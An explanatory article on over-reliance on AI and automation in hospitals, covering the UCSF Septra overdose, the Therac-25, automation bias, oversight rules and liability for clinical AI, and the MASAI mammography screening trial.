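# Over-reliance on AI and robots in clinical care, and how to keep patient-safety checks working

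## How hospitals catch errors, and how automation can displace the checks

Over-reliance on AI and robots in clinical care is the tendency of doctors, nurses and pharmacists to trust a machine more than its accuracy on the case at hand warrants. Hospitals use software that reads scans, suggests diagnoses and warns about drug doses, and robots that pack pills, carry supplies between wards and assist in surgery. Some of the software is AI in the current sense, including large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Much of it is older and follows fixed rules, but staff can rely too heavily on either kind.

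Hospitals assume that people make mistakes, so they build safety checks into care to catch errors before they reach the patient. Automation can improve those checks or add new ones. It can also displace a check by removing it, making it depend on the machine, or leaving the hospital without people who can do it.

Clinicians and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want a clinician to check every consequential decision that involves a machine. Others would let a system with a proven record act without that check. A third group, thinking mostly of robots, wants machines to do the fetching and counting so that staff have more time for patients and for checking. Each position assumes something about how checks work and why they fail, and a single drug order can illustrate most of this.

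### The checks around one drug order

Suppose a doctor in a large American hospital orders an antibiotic for a child through the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts and carries orders between staff. Children's doses usually depend on body weight, and the software calculates them. AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a case commentary on the US government's patient-safety site, describes the steps. The program multiplies the recommended daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram, by the child's weight in kilograms. It divides the result by the number of doses per day, then rounds to an amount a nurse can measure or a fraction of a tablet she can break off. If the doctor orders a dose outside the recommended range, the program shows a warning.

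After a doctor electronically signs an order at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), it must go through a pharmacist before it reaches the nurse, according to *The Pharmacist*, O'Reilly's preview of a chapter from *The Digital Doctor* by Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician and longtime writer on patient safety. Teaching hospitals whose patients take many interacting drugs generally work this way.

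A person or machine then fills the order. O'Reilly's *The Robot*, from the same book, describes a small pharmacy that Wachter visited, where a technician read a printed label and gathered the pills from bottles or blister strips. Gathering pills by hand works as an informal check, because the technician sees how many there are. Finally, a nurse at the bedside scans the barcode on the package, and software compares the package with the order on file.

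These steps check different things. The dose warning compares the order with a reference range. The pharmacist compares it with what they know about the drug and the patient. The barcode scan only compares the package with the order. Machines that audit dispensing have the same limit. *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* describes one that reads the prescription from a barcode, reads the drug's own barcode, and weighs the tablets to check the quantity. It can find a wrong drug or a wrong count, but not a wrong prescription, because it checks everything else against the prescription.

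So an early error can carry through many later steps. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) described a case in which a clinician entered a child's weight in pounds into a record that expected kilograms. This roughly doubled the recorded weight, and the child later received about twice the appropriate dose. Later checks that used the recorded weight could not have caught the error. In another of Pew's cases, a nurse gave a drug despite a doctor's instruction not to, because the instruction was in a field that only the pharmacy could see.

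The chain of checks can miss most errors. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Vázquez-Cornejo, Morales-Ríos and colleagues followed children through the first phase of chemotherapy at one hospital in Mexico. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that arose in prescriptions, and 94.8% of the wrong-dose errors spread through the system. The study covered one hospital and one demanding treatment, so its figures are weak evidence about hospitals in general, but they are a reason not to idealize how well checks worked before automation.

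### The overdose of 2013

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy came to UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease whose effects include repeated infections, and he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day to limit them. That evening the hospital gave him 38½ tablets at once. Wachter, who interviewed everyone involved, told the story in his book and again in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

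A pharmacist had asked the resident, a doctor in training, to correct an earlier entry so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the order called for 160 milligrams for every kilogram of the boy's weight. Salber explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a review of the book, that the software defaulted to whichever unit the prescriber had used last. In the interview, Wachter calls the mistake "not that hard to make".

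The arithmetic is easy to run backwards. At 160 milligrams each, 38½ tablets hold 6,160 milligrams, and 6,160 divided by 160 milligrams per kilogram gives a body weight of 38.5 kilograms. Because the tablet's strength and the mistyped dose share the number 160, the count of tablets simply equals the boy's weight in kilograms. (Accounts that speak of 39 tablets have rounded up.)

The mistaken keystroke in this first step came during a re-entry that a safety check had prompted. This slip could hardly have happened on paper. Wachter explained in a talk covered by the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) that a handwritten order would have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them, with no unit to get wrong.

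The resident and the pharmacist each dismissed a warning about the order. Both saw that the number was right but missed that the unit was wrong. The pharmacist shared a room about the size of a camper van with three colleagues, and warnings came up on about half the drugs he handled. His response was common. *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses* (Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues, 2014) notes that prescribers frequently order doses outside the recommended range and tend to ignore the warnings that follow, and that the design of the software causes some of the errors. Drug warnings are only a small part of the false alarms that staff hear in a day, according to O'Reilly's *The Alerts*, another of Wachter's chapters.

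The approved order went to a robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot picked tablets off shelves, sealed them in bar-coded packets and bound the packets onto plastic rings. For this order, it packed 38½ tablets onto half a dozen rings. In a passage quoted on Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr's blog, the pharmacist told Wachter that technicians now only sorted the robot's output by location. The hospital no longer had a pharmacist check the robot's work, the pharmacist said, "because the idea is you're paying so much money because it's so accurate."

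When its robotic pharmacy opened, UCSF reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses and said the machines would leave pharmacists and nurses more time for patients. By that measure, the robot made no error in 2013 either, because it supplied the 38½ tablets that the order called for.

The packets reached a nurse who had been at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. She thought the dose looked large. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office*, she considered asking the head nurse, saw that the head nurse was busy, and wondered whether the boy might be in a research study. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had both approved the order, and she believed the scanner would check whether the dose was right. She scanned the first tablet, and the display showed that 38 more were needed. UCSF's own announcement had also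 described the bedside scan as verifying "the correct dosage for the patient", but the scan checked only that the tablets matched the order.

The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them without objecting, Salber writes. He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and a tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Then he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and recovered. The hospital fired nobody and chose to publicise the case. Its formal inquiry into the causes found numerous faults in its systems, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015).

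The built-in safeguards flagged the dose to the resident and the pharmacist, who each chose to keep it. Later in the chain, the robot raised no alarm, and the scanner confirmed the order to a nurse who already doubted it. A common summary, given in The Hospitalist, is wrong about these later steps because it says that the safeguards flagged the dose each time and that a person chose to keep it each time. The error matters because louder warnings, or staff who heeded them better, might have stopped the order early on but would not have helped the nurse.

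Wachter thinks that under the old system, a technician pouring Septra out of a jar would probably have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on. Carr says "almost certainly". Nobody can test the claim, and the Mexican figures are a reason to doubt that people generally catch wrong doses. The guess seems sound for this dose, since the tablets filled half a cup. It would be a poor guess for the child whose weight was entered as pounds, because two tablets instead of one would not look unusual. Wachter does not want to go back to the old system. Asked whether the technology makes care safer on balance, he answered "unambiguously yes".

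### Why a second check may add little

Wachter counts five or six points where somebody could have caught the order. To explain how it passed them all, he uses the "Swiss cheese" model of the English psychologist James Reason, in which each layer of defence has holes and harm follows when the holes line up. O'Reilly's *The System* traces the model to Reason's study of terrible mistakes in fields from nuclear power to aviation. The model does not predict how often the holes will line up, which depends on whether the layers fail separately or together.

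The chance that an error gets past two checks is the chance that the first misses it, times the chance that the second misses an error *which the first has already missed*:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

People get the last term wrong. Suppose each check, tested by itself, misses 10% of errors (a round number for illustration; nobody has measured the rates at UCSF). If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors the first let through, so 1% of all errors reach the patient. If the second misses half of the errors the first let through, 5% reach the patient.

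Suppose there are 1,000 errors, and each of two checks misses 100 of them. The rows below differ only in which 100 errors the second check misses.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Errors, out of 1,000, that pass both | Second check's miss rate when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% (independent) | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% |

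The right-hand column stays the same, so a hospital that audits each check separately will get the same reassuring figure whether the second check catches most of the errors the first one missed or none of them. To find out, it would have to count how many errors the second check stopped after the first had missed them. The gap also widens as checks are added. Five independent checks that each miss 10% would let through one error in 100,000, while five that all miss the same 10% would let through one in ten.

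An independent check does not rely on the result it is meant to test. The bedside scan at UCSF was an independent check for wrong packets, but it could not catch any wrong orders because it compared each packet with the order and assumed the order was correct.

The people relied on one another in much the same way. The nurse reasoned that the order had already come through a doctor and a pharmacist. The pharmacist, as Wachter's interviewer recalled from the book, reasoned that he knew the doctor was good and that there might be a new protocol. Both inferences have some basis, because a competent colleague's approval is evidence that an order is sound if the colleague has actually examined it. But when everyone reasons this way, each person relies on the others' approval and nobody checks the dose. This can happen without a machine. When two nurses double-check a calculation, their checks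 are no longer independent if the second reads the first's answer before working out her own.

### Three ways to displace a check

The simplest way automation can displace a check is by removing it. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that caused deaths and serious injuries.

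The Therac-25 could treat with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out, or fire a much more intense electron beam into a foil to produce X-rays. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path, so safety depended on the turntable's position matching the beam. On AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, software was a convenience because people could run the machines by hand, and electromechanical interlocks physically blocked the beam when the settings did not match. Computing Cases' *System Safety* reports that the Therac-25 ran entirely under software control and that its designers removed many of the hardware interlocks, which made software almost completely responsible for safe operation.

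The older model supplied an accidental experiment. A related software fault existed on the Therac-20, BTW Media reports, and there it could blow fuses or trip breakers, but independent protective circuits kept the beam from switching on. With the interlocks in place a bug of this kind was a nuisance for the maintenance staff. After the accidents AECL added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, which Leveson and Turner call an independent safety mechanism, effective against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The engineers did not have to foresee the next bug for the circuit to work. (No official body ever investigated the accidents, as Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, cautions, so the record of how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete.)

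UCSF also removed a check when it stopped having a pharmacist review the robot's output, but the failure at the bedside was more instructive. A nurse still scanned the packet and had to decide whether to give the drug, but that check had come to depend on the machine. An inspector would have found every step in place, which makes this kind of displacement harder to see than a missing interlock. It can also occur in hardware. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, that where designers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup appears on the diagram as a second layer but can fail along with the first.

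A check can also disappear because nobody is left who can perform it. A hypothetical hospital might still require a pharmacist to confirm every child's weight-based dose, but after fifteen years of software doing the calculations, few of its pharmacists might notice a wrong answer. Some would have lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Others would have trained with the software from the start and never learned the skill, which is called never-skilling. How far either process has gone in real hospitals is an empirical question. Management can restore a deleted step with a memo, and it can redesign a dependent check by giving the nurse something other than the order to compare the dose with, such as the usual maximum for a child of that weight. Lost skill is harder to restore, because rebuilding it takes years and requires teachers who still have it.

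### Over-reliance, bias and complacency

Whether trusting a machine is over-reliance depends on what it is trusted to do. It was reasonable to trust the UCSF robot almost completely to pick the tablets on the order, given its record of 350,000 doses without a mistake. But that accuracy was no evidence that the order itself made sense, so treating the robot's sealed packets as a sign that it did was over-reliance.

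Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, despite contrary evidence. In the textbook case, the nurse saw a heap of tablets unlike any dose she had heard of, but she set that evidence aside when the scan matched the order. The definition that opens Wachter's chapter about her, in O'Reilly's *The Nurse*, describes people who discount other sources of information, including their own eyes and ears. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) discusses another nurse, who found that a handwritten entry in the medication record conflicted with the display on an automated drug cabinet. She believed the display, gave a very high dose of insulin, and only then looked into it further. Similarly, a doctor who feels uneasy about a dose may let it through because no warning came up.

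Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely because it usually works. A complacent person misses conflicting evidence because he has stopped looking for it. The term fits UCSF's decision to stop checking the robot, and it fits AECL even better. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the first safety analysis of the machine left out the software, although nearly all of the responsibility for safety rested on it. When problems began, the investigators assumed a hardware fault and examined only the hardware. Both examples suggest that an organisation can be complacent on behalf of staff who have no say, such as the nurse, who did not choose to leave the robot unchecked.

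The two dismissed warnings fit neither term. The resident and the pharmacist each overrode a correct warning, which is the reverse of over-reliance. This is usually called alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so few of them matter. Yet in the same few seconds, both glanced at the order screen and accepted it with the wrong unit. Clinicians trust different parts of the same computer system differently, and can distrust one part too much and another too little. Advice simply to be more sceptical of technology would have made the pharmacist even quicker to dismiss the warning.

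Bias and complacency both grow when a technology has a good record. Wachter told The World that staff defer to the technology because they have grown accustomed to its being "righter than we are". In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he raises the same concern about AI systems whose answers read like a colleague's. He recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a physician the safeguard against an AI that was right the last twenty times and then goes wrong. Twenty correct answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they feel at the bedside, because a system with a 10% chance of error in each case, independent of the others, will produce such a run about 12% of the time.

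## The case for a clinician's check on every consequential decision

Most organisations that represent doctors and nurses want a licensed clinician to examine software's suggestions, such as a diagnosis or a dose, before they change a patient's care. They want this check even when the software has a long record of correct answers.

The American Medical Association adopted policies in June 2026 to keep AI under physician oversight. "AI has enormous potential in health care, but it cannot replace physician judgment," said its chief executive, John Whyte, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The American Nurses Association wants nurses to "remain the accountable decision-makers for patient care". ECRI, a non-profit that investigates the safety of care, ranked AI in diagnosis first among its patient-safety concerns for 2026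 (*AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*). It still expects AI to make some diagnoses faster and more accurate. It wants hospitals to teach staff to treat AI as merely a tool, use their own judgement and get second opinions on AI diagnoses, according to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026).

In its *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024), National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, claims a right to override AI decisions when that is clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or dismissal. In July 2026 the union pressed North Carolina for enforceable measures, including a right to override "any A.I. output". But a nurse with that right can still accept every output without reading it. A duty to check is more demanding, and the plainest version comes from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence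 claims against the National Health Service in England. In its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, NHS Resolution tells clinicians that they "should always check the results of an AI process" before making a clinical decision, as they would with any other test.

The World Medical Association, which represents doctors internationally, stops short of requiring a clinician's check on every decision. Its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". A person could be accountable for a machine's work without seeing each result.

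### The argument

The first reason for a clinician's check is that clinicians have information the software lacks. In a magazine published by National Nurses United, a clinician describes finding "the really sick ones" by asking nurses whether they are concerned about any of their patients. Those concerns may never appear in the record the software uses.

A clinician who knows something an AI system doesn't can catch its error, but the check protects the patient only if the clinician uses that knowledge. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, tells her GP that she has just had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system works from her recent blood tests and recommends a higher dose. An illness like hers can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so what she told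 the GP should have stopped the increase. The GP follows the recommendation anyway, and a week later the patient is in hospital with a bleed that needs surgery.

The premise that a clinician has information the software lacks is strong at a bedside but much weaker in a reading room. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has usually never met the patient and works from much the same images as the software.

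Clinicians and software also make different kinds of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, lists fatigue, fixing on an early diagnosis and ending the search for a diagnosis too soon among the human failings. Software does not tire, but it can rely on a spurious correlation in its training data or become less accurate when the patient population changes. Clinicians and software can catch each other's errors if they go wrong on different patients.

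However, the doctor and the program may both miss the same error, as any two checks can. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, both will draw the same wrong conclusion from the incorrect result. For this reason, *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, a framework for intensive-care doctors, warns against treating agreement with a language model as independent confirmation. It advises working out the clinical picture before consulting the AI, at least for high-risk decisions. The premise therefore depends partly on whether the clinician makes her own assessment first, and on whether she notices the AI's errors, which experiments have tested.

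The last premise is that someone must answer for the decision. "Artificial intelligence tools are not licensed," the California union leader Lorena Gonzalez said in a National Nurses United release, and they take no oath to do no harm. A court cannot punish or retrain a program. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* adds that patients should be able to identify the clinician and the institution responsible for the information used in their care, and that a general assurance that a human is "in the loop" does not identify either.

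Accountability alone does not justify a check on each decision. A hospital could accept liability for a machine's errors and pay for them itself, as it does for a faulty lift, without a doctor looking at individual cases. Defenders of the check must also argue that a person can properly answer only for a decision they had a real chance to make. That seems right, but it also implies that nobody should be blamed for a decision they had no means of examining.

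### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law built on this view. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article.

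*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* explains that medical AI may count as high-risk if it is a regulated medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body to assess it. For such a system, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but not that a doctor confirm each result. For remote biometric identification, the Act does require two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so its drafters could have written a similar rule for medicine but did not.

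None of these oversight duties binds a hospital's AI devices yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Sánchez sets out:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, including most AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

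American law also uses the clinician's check to decide which software the regulator must examine. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise clinicians are not medical devices, and their makers need no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A doctor can repeat the calculation if a dose calculator displays the child's weight, the recommended dose per kilogram and the source of that figure, but not if a program gives only a risk score.

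In revised guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its reading of the law. It said it would not enforce the device rules against a program that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the rest of the test. In effect, the doctor's ability to check the program's advice replaces the FDA's review. But because the test concerns whether doctors can check the advice, a program keeps its exemption even if every doctor who uses it accepts the advice without checking.

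Some American states have gone further and regulated the clinician. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates to the state medical board's standard. California's legislature passed AB 2575 in 2026. Its author, Assemblymember Ortega, summed up the bill by saying that most Californians want "their nurse—not a robot—making the final call". The governor had until 30 September to sign or veto it, according to National Nurses United (2026). Some nurses on strike in New York in early 2026 carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse", according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

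### Liability for following and for refusing

A doctor who must decide whether to accept a machine's advice can err by following bad advice or rejecting good advice, and a patient may sue over either.

English courts would apply the *Bolam* test, which long predates AI. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, and *Bolitho* adds that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law handles harm from AI. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the panel thinks a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads a scan with or without AI. AI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue the program. A professional who fails to oversee an AI tool's output properly, or does not understand the tool well enough,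 risks a finding of negligence, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

The GP in the warfarin case would probably fail this test if the patient's lawyers could show that no responsible doctor would have raised the dose so soon after a stomach illness. If nothing in front of her had pointed to a problem, she would argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, and Clyde & Co expect that this defence, if it succeeds, would defeat the claim. The patient would then have to claim against the developer. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products, dates from a time of physical goods and is hard to apply to pure software. A chatbot on the doctor's screen might not count as a product, even though an X-ray machine with built-in AI might. So a patient injured by a defective tool could find that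 nobody is liable to compensate them.

Clinicians can also face legal risk for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. A court may hold that against her if her reason does not withstand logical analysis. The risk grows as AI tools become more common. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that once guidelines have adopted a validated tool, an unreasonable failure to use it could attract criticism, while adopting a poorly validated one too early could also be negligent. American malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and Sánchez describes an awkward period before using AI becomes customary or declining to use it becomes negligent.

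A tool that is right more often than doctors overall may still be worse for a particular group of patients, so a better average does not oblige a doctor to defer to it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that legal responsibility should depend on whether an institution has validated the tool and whether people can explain its output, not on statistical performance alone. She would keep the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker. This protects a doctor who has a reason for refusing the tool's advice, but does little for one who refuses it out of habit.

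The Medical Protection Society, which defends and indemnifies doctors, calls the clinician in this position a "liability sink" because she absorbs the legal blame for a system she did not design and may barely understand. The Society has a stake in the argument because it helps pay for such claims, and its warning that doctors could be "wholly liable" applies more to some doctors than others. An NHS hospital trust owes patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it can seldom avoid liability by blaming the software. NHS Resolution, which covers negligence claims arising from NHS care, thinks patients are far more likely to sue the treating organisation than the developer. An employed hospital doctor therefore has less to fear from a damages award than from her professional regulator, while a doctor in private practice can face both damages and regulatory action.

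Few actual cases are available. Daniel Sokol's opinion article "Six rules for doctors using AI" (*BMJ*, September 2026) reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which the use of AI was a possible factor, according to Sánchez. These patients' claims do not establish that AI caused any injury. HSJ (2026) found that the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, received complaints about eight doctors' use of AI in 2025 and complaints about five more doctors in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the eight 2025 complaints at the first sift and investigated two. Negligence claims can take years to appear, so the low count is weak evidence of how much harm current tools are doing.

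The law is changing fastest for developers. A new EU directive on product liability expressly covers software, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. According to the Medical Protection Society (MPS), a court may presume a defect that is at least probable if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive also stops suppliers from using contracts to exclude their liability, a practice the MPS had raised with Irish regulators, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). The MPS wants Britain to adopt similar rules. These would spread the cost of a wrong recommendation more fairly, but the GP would still have only a few minutes to spot it.

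### A signature without the means to check

Critics of mandatory review think it can produce only a signature. As Sánchez points out, a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Something like this seems to have happened in an NHS case described by Fortune (2025). Clinicians are required to review the output of this type of AI tool before it enters the patient's record, but the medical practice appears to have let factual errors through, and the patient was misdiagnosed.

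Clinicians often have little information with which to check an AI system's output. AHRQ, the American government agency that runs the PSNet site, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output, who must stay alert for errors with limited insight into how the system reached its conclusion. The nursing researcher Patricia Ball Dunlap argues in a release from the University of Minnesota that a nurse who cannot tell why an algorithm flagged a patient will find it harder to speak up for that patient.

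Clinicians cannot catch some errors by checking individual patients, however carefully they do it. Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial algorithm that picked out patients for extra care, using data on 49,618 people at one American hospital. The algorithm used past spending to measure how ill each patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. Sánchez reports that when the researchers simulated a version that measured illness directly, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor approving the selections one by one would have found each of them plausible, because the error was visible only to someone who compared the whole list with the patients left off it.

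Defenders of the check mostly accept that clinicians need better means of carrying it out. National Nurses United wants clinicians to have access to a rationale they can understand, and the British Medical Association, the UK doctors' union, wants doctors to be able to challenge AI decisions and developers to be held accountable. A 2025 white paper that the Medical Protection Society's foundation produced with the University of York and a Bradford research institute goes further. It recommends that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information but no recommendation. The GP in the warfarin case would see the blood results laid out clearly, perhaps with a note about recent illness, and would have to decide the dose herself. The decision would then be more her own than if she had clicked "accept" on a recommended dose. But patients would lose out whenever the AI's recommendation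 would have been better than her decision.

This objection is decisive against a rule that requires only a clinician's signature. It is weaker against a rule that also guarantees clinicians time, information and freedom to refuse. Even under that better rule, clinicians would have missed the problem with the spending algorithm, so a hospital that checks every case still needs someone to examine results across many cases.

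### The cost in attention

Checking takes time, and clinicians have a fixed amount of it. The General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that some doctors interviewed for the council doubted that AI saved them time, because they did not trust certain diagnostic tools and spent longer checking the results.

Suppose a doctor has an hour to review 120 outputs, 12 of which carry a serious risk (the numbers are invented). If she divides her time equally, each output gets 30 seconds. If she spends three minutes on each risky one, the other 108 get about 13 seconds each. A rule that requires a proper look at every output pushes her towards dividing her time equally, which is worse for the patients in most danger.

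Guarding against liability adds to the doctor's workload. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for one difficult diagnosis, but at a minute each, the notes for 120 outputs would take two hours, twice as long as the doctor had for the review itself. The doctor would probably start clicking through the outputs, as the pharmacist at UCSF did with his warnings.

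The usual reply is that the rule covers only consequential decisions. Under the intensive-care framework, for example, doctors cross-check treatment suggestions that carry significant risk, and few people would want a doctor to approve every appointment reminder. But a hospital then has to decide in advance which decisions are consequential, and the type of decision is a poor guide. Any sensible list would have classed the Septra order at UCSF as routine. A rule based on dose size would have flagged it, but software would probably have to apply that rule, and any order it marked as routine would reach the patient without a clinician's check.

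## The case for letting proven systems act without a case-by-case check

A hospital that exempts routine decisions from review already lets some software act without a clinician checking each case. Advocates of such autonomous systems think hospitals should do this openly, for narrow tasks on which the system's error rate has been measured.

The most outspoken advocates are officials and company founders. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that automated prescription renewal interested him partly as "a way to use our healthcare workforce efficiently". Adam Oskowitz, a doctor, co-founded Doctronic, which supplies the renewal software. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he wants to hand many routine tasks to AI, such as ordering tests and analysing the results, so that doctors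 can manage thousands more patients. Some radiologists hold the milder view that AI can replace some second human readings in breast screening but not the first.

Their argument starts from the cost of checking. Suppose a system gets 20 cases in every 1,000 wrong, and a clinician reviews all 1,000 at two minutes each (the figures are invented). She catches half the errors, which is ten. She also overrules 1% of the 980 correct answers, which adds about ten new errors. After 33 hours of work there are as many errors as before. In general, a check is worth keeping when

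$$e\,c\,H > (1-e)\,w\,h + k$$

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that she overrules. *H* is the harm from an uncaught system error, *h* is the harm from overruling a correct answer, and *k* is the loss from making one check, including whatever else she would have done with the time.

The argument can fail on any of these terms. If the system's errors kill people and the clinician's errors lead only to an unnecessary blood test, catching ten of the system's errors far outweighs adding ten of the clinician's, and the check should stay. The argument also depends heavily on *c*, which falls if clinicians tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

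The burden of checking each case, *k*, is highest where clinicians are scarce, as in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain this because they lack experienced breast radiologists. Each reader may interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The workload will probably grow, because guidelines now recommend screening for more age groups.

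### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The best evidence for reducing human checks comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden either to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results.

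In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of her reading, so she had to look for herself first. The software failed on 342 mammograms, and two radiologists read those, as usual.

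*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that are found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines the two reports.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
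|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening clears) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

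In the AI group, screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost no extra false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to find early.

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than the usual rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the statistical uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore passed narrowly and did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

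The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% in the AI group (338 of about 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the other (262 of about 355). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. The next round of screening would presumably have caught some of the rest. Others might never have caused the woman any trouble, so finding them would have led to treatment she did not need. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type usually suspected of being overdiagnosed in this way, did not increase. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out.

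The MASAI trial reduced second readings, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The average was about 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the control group.

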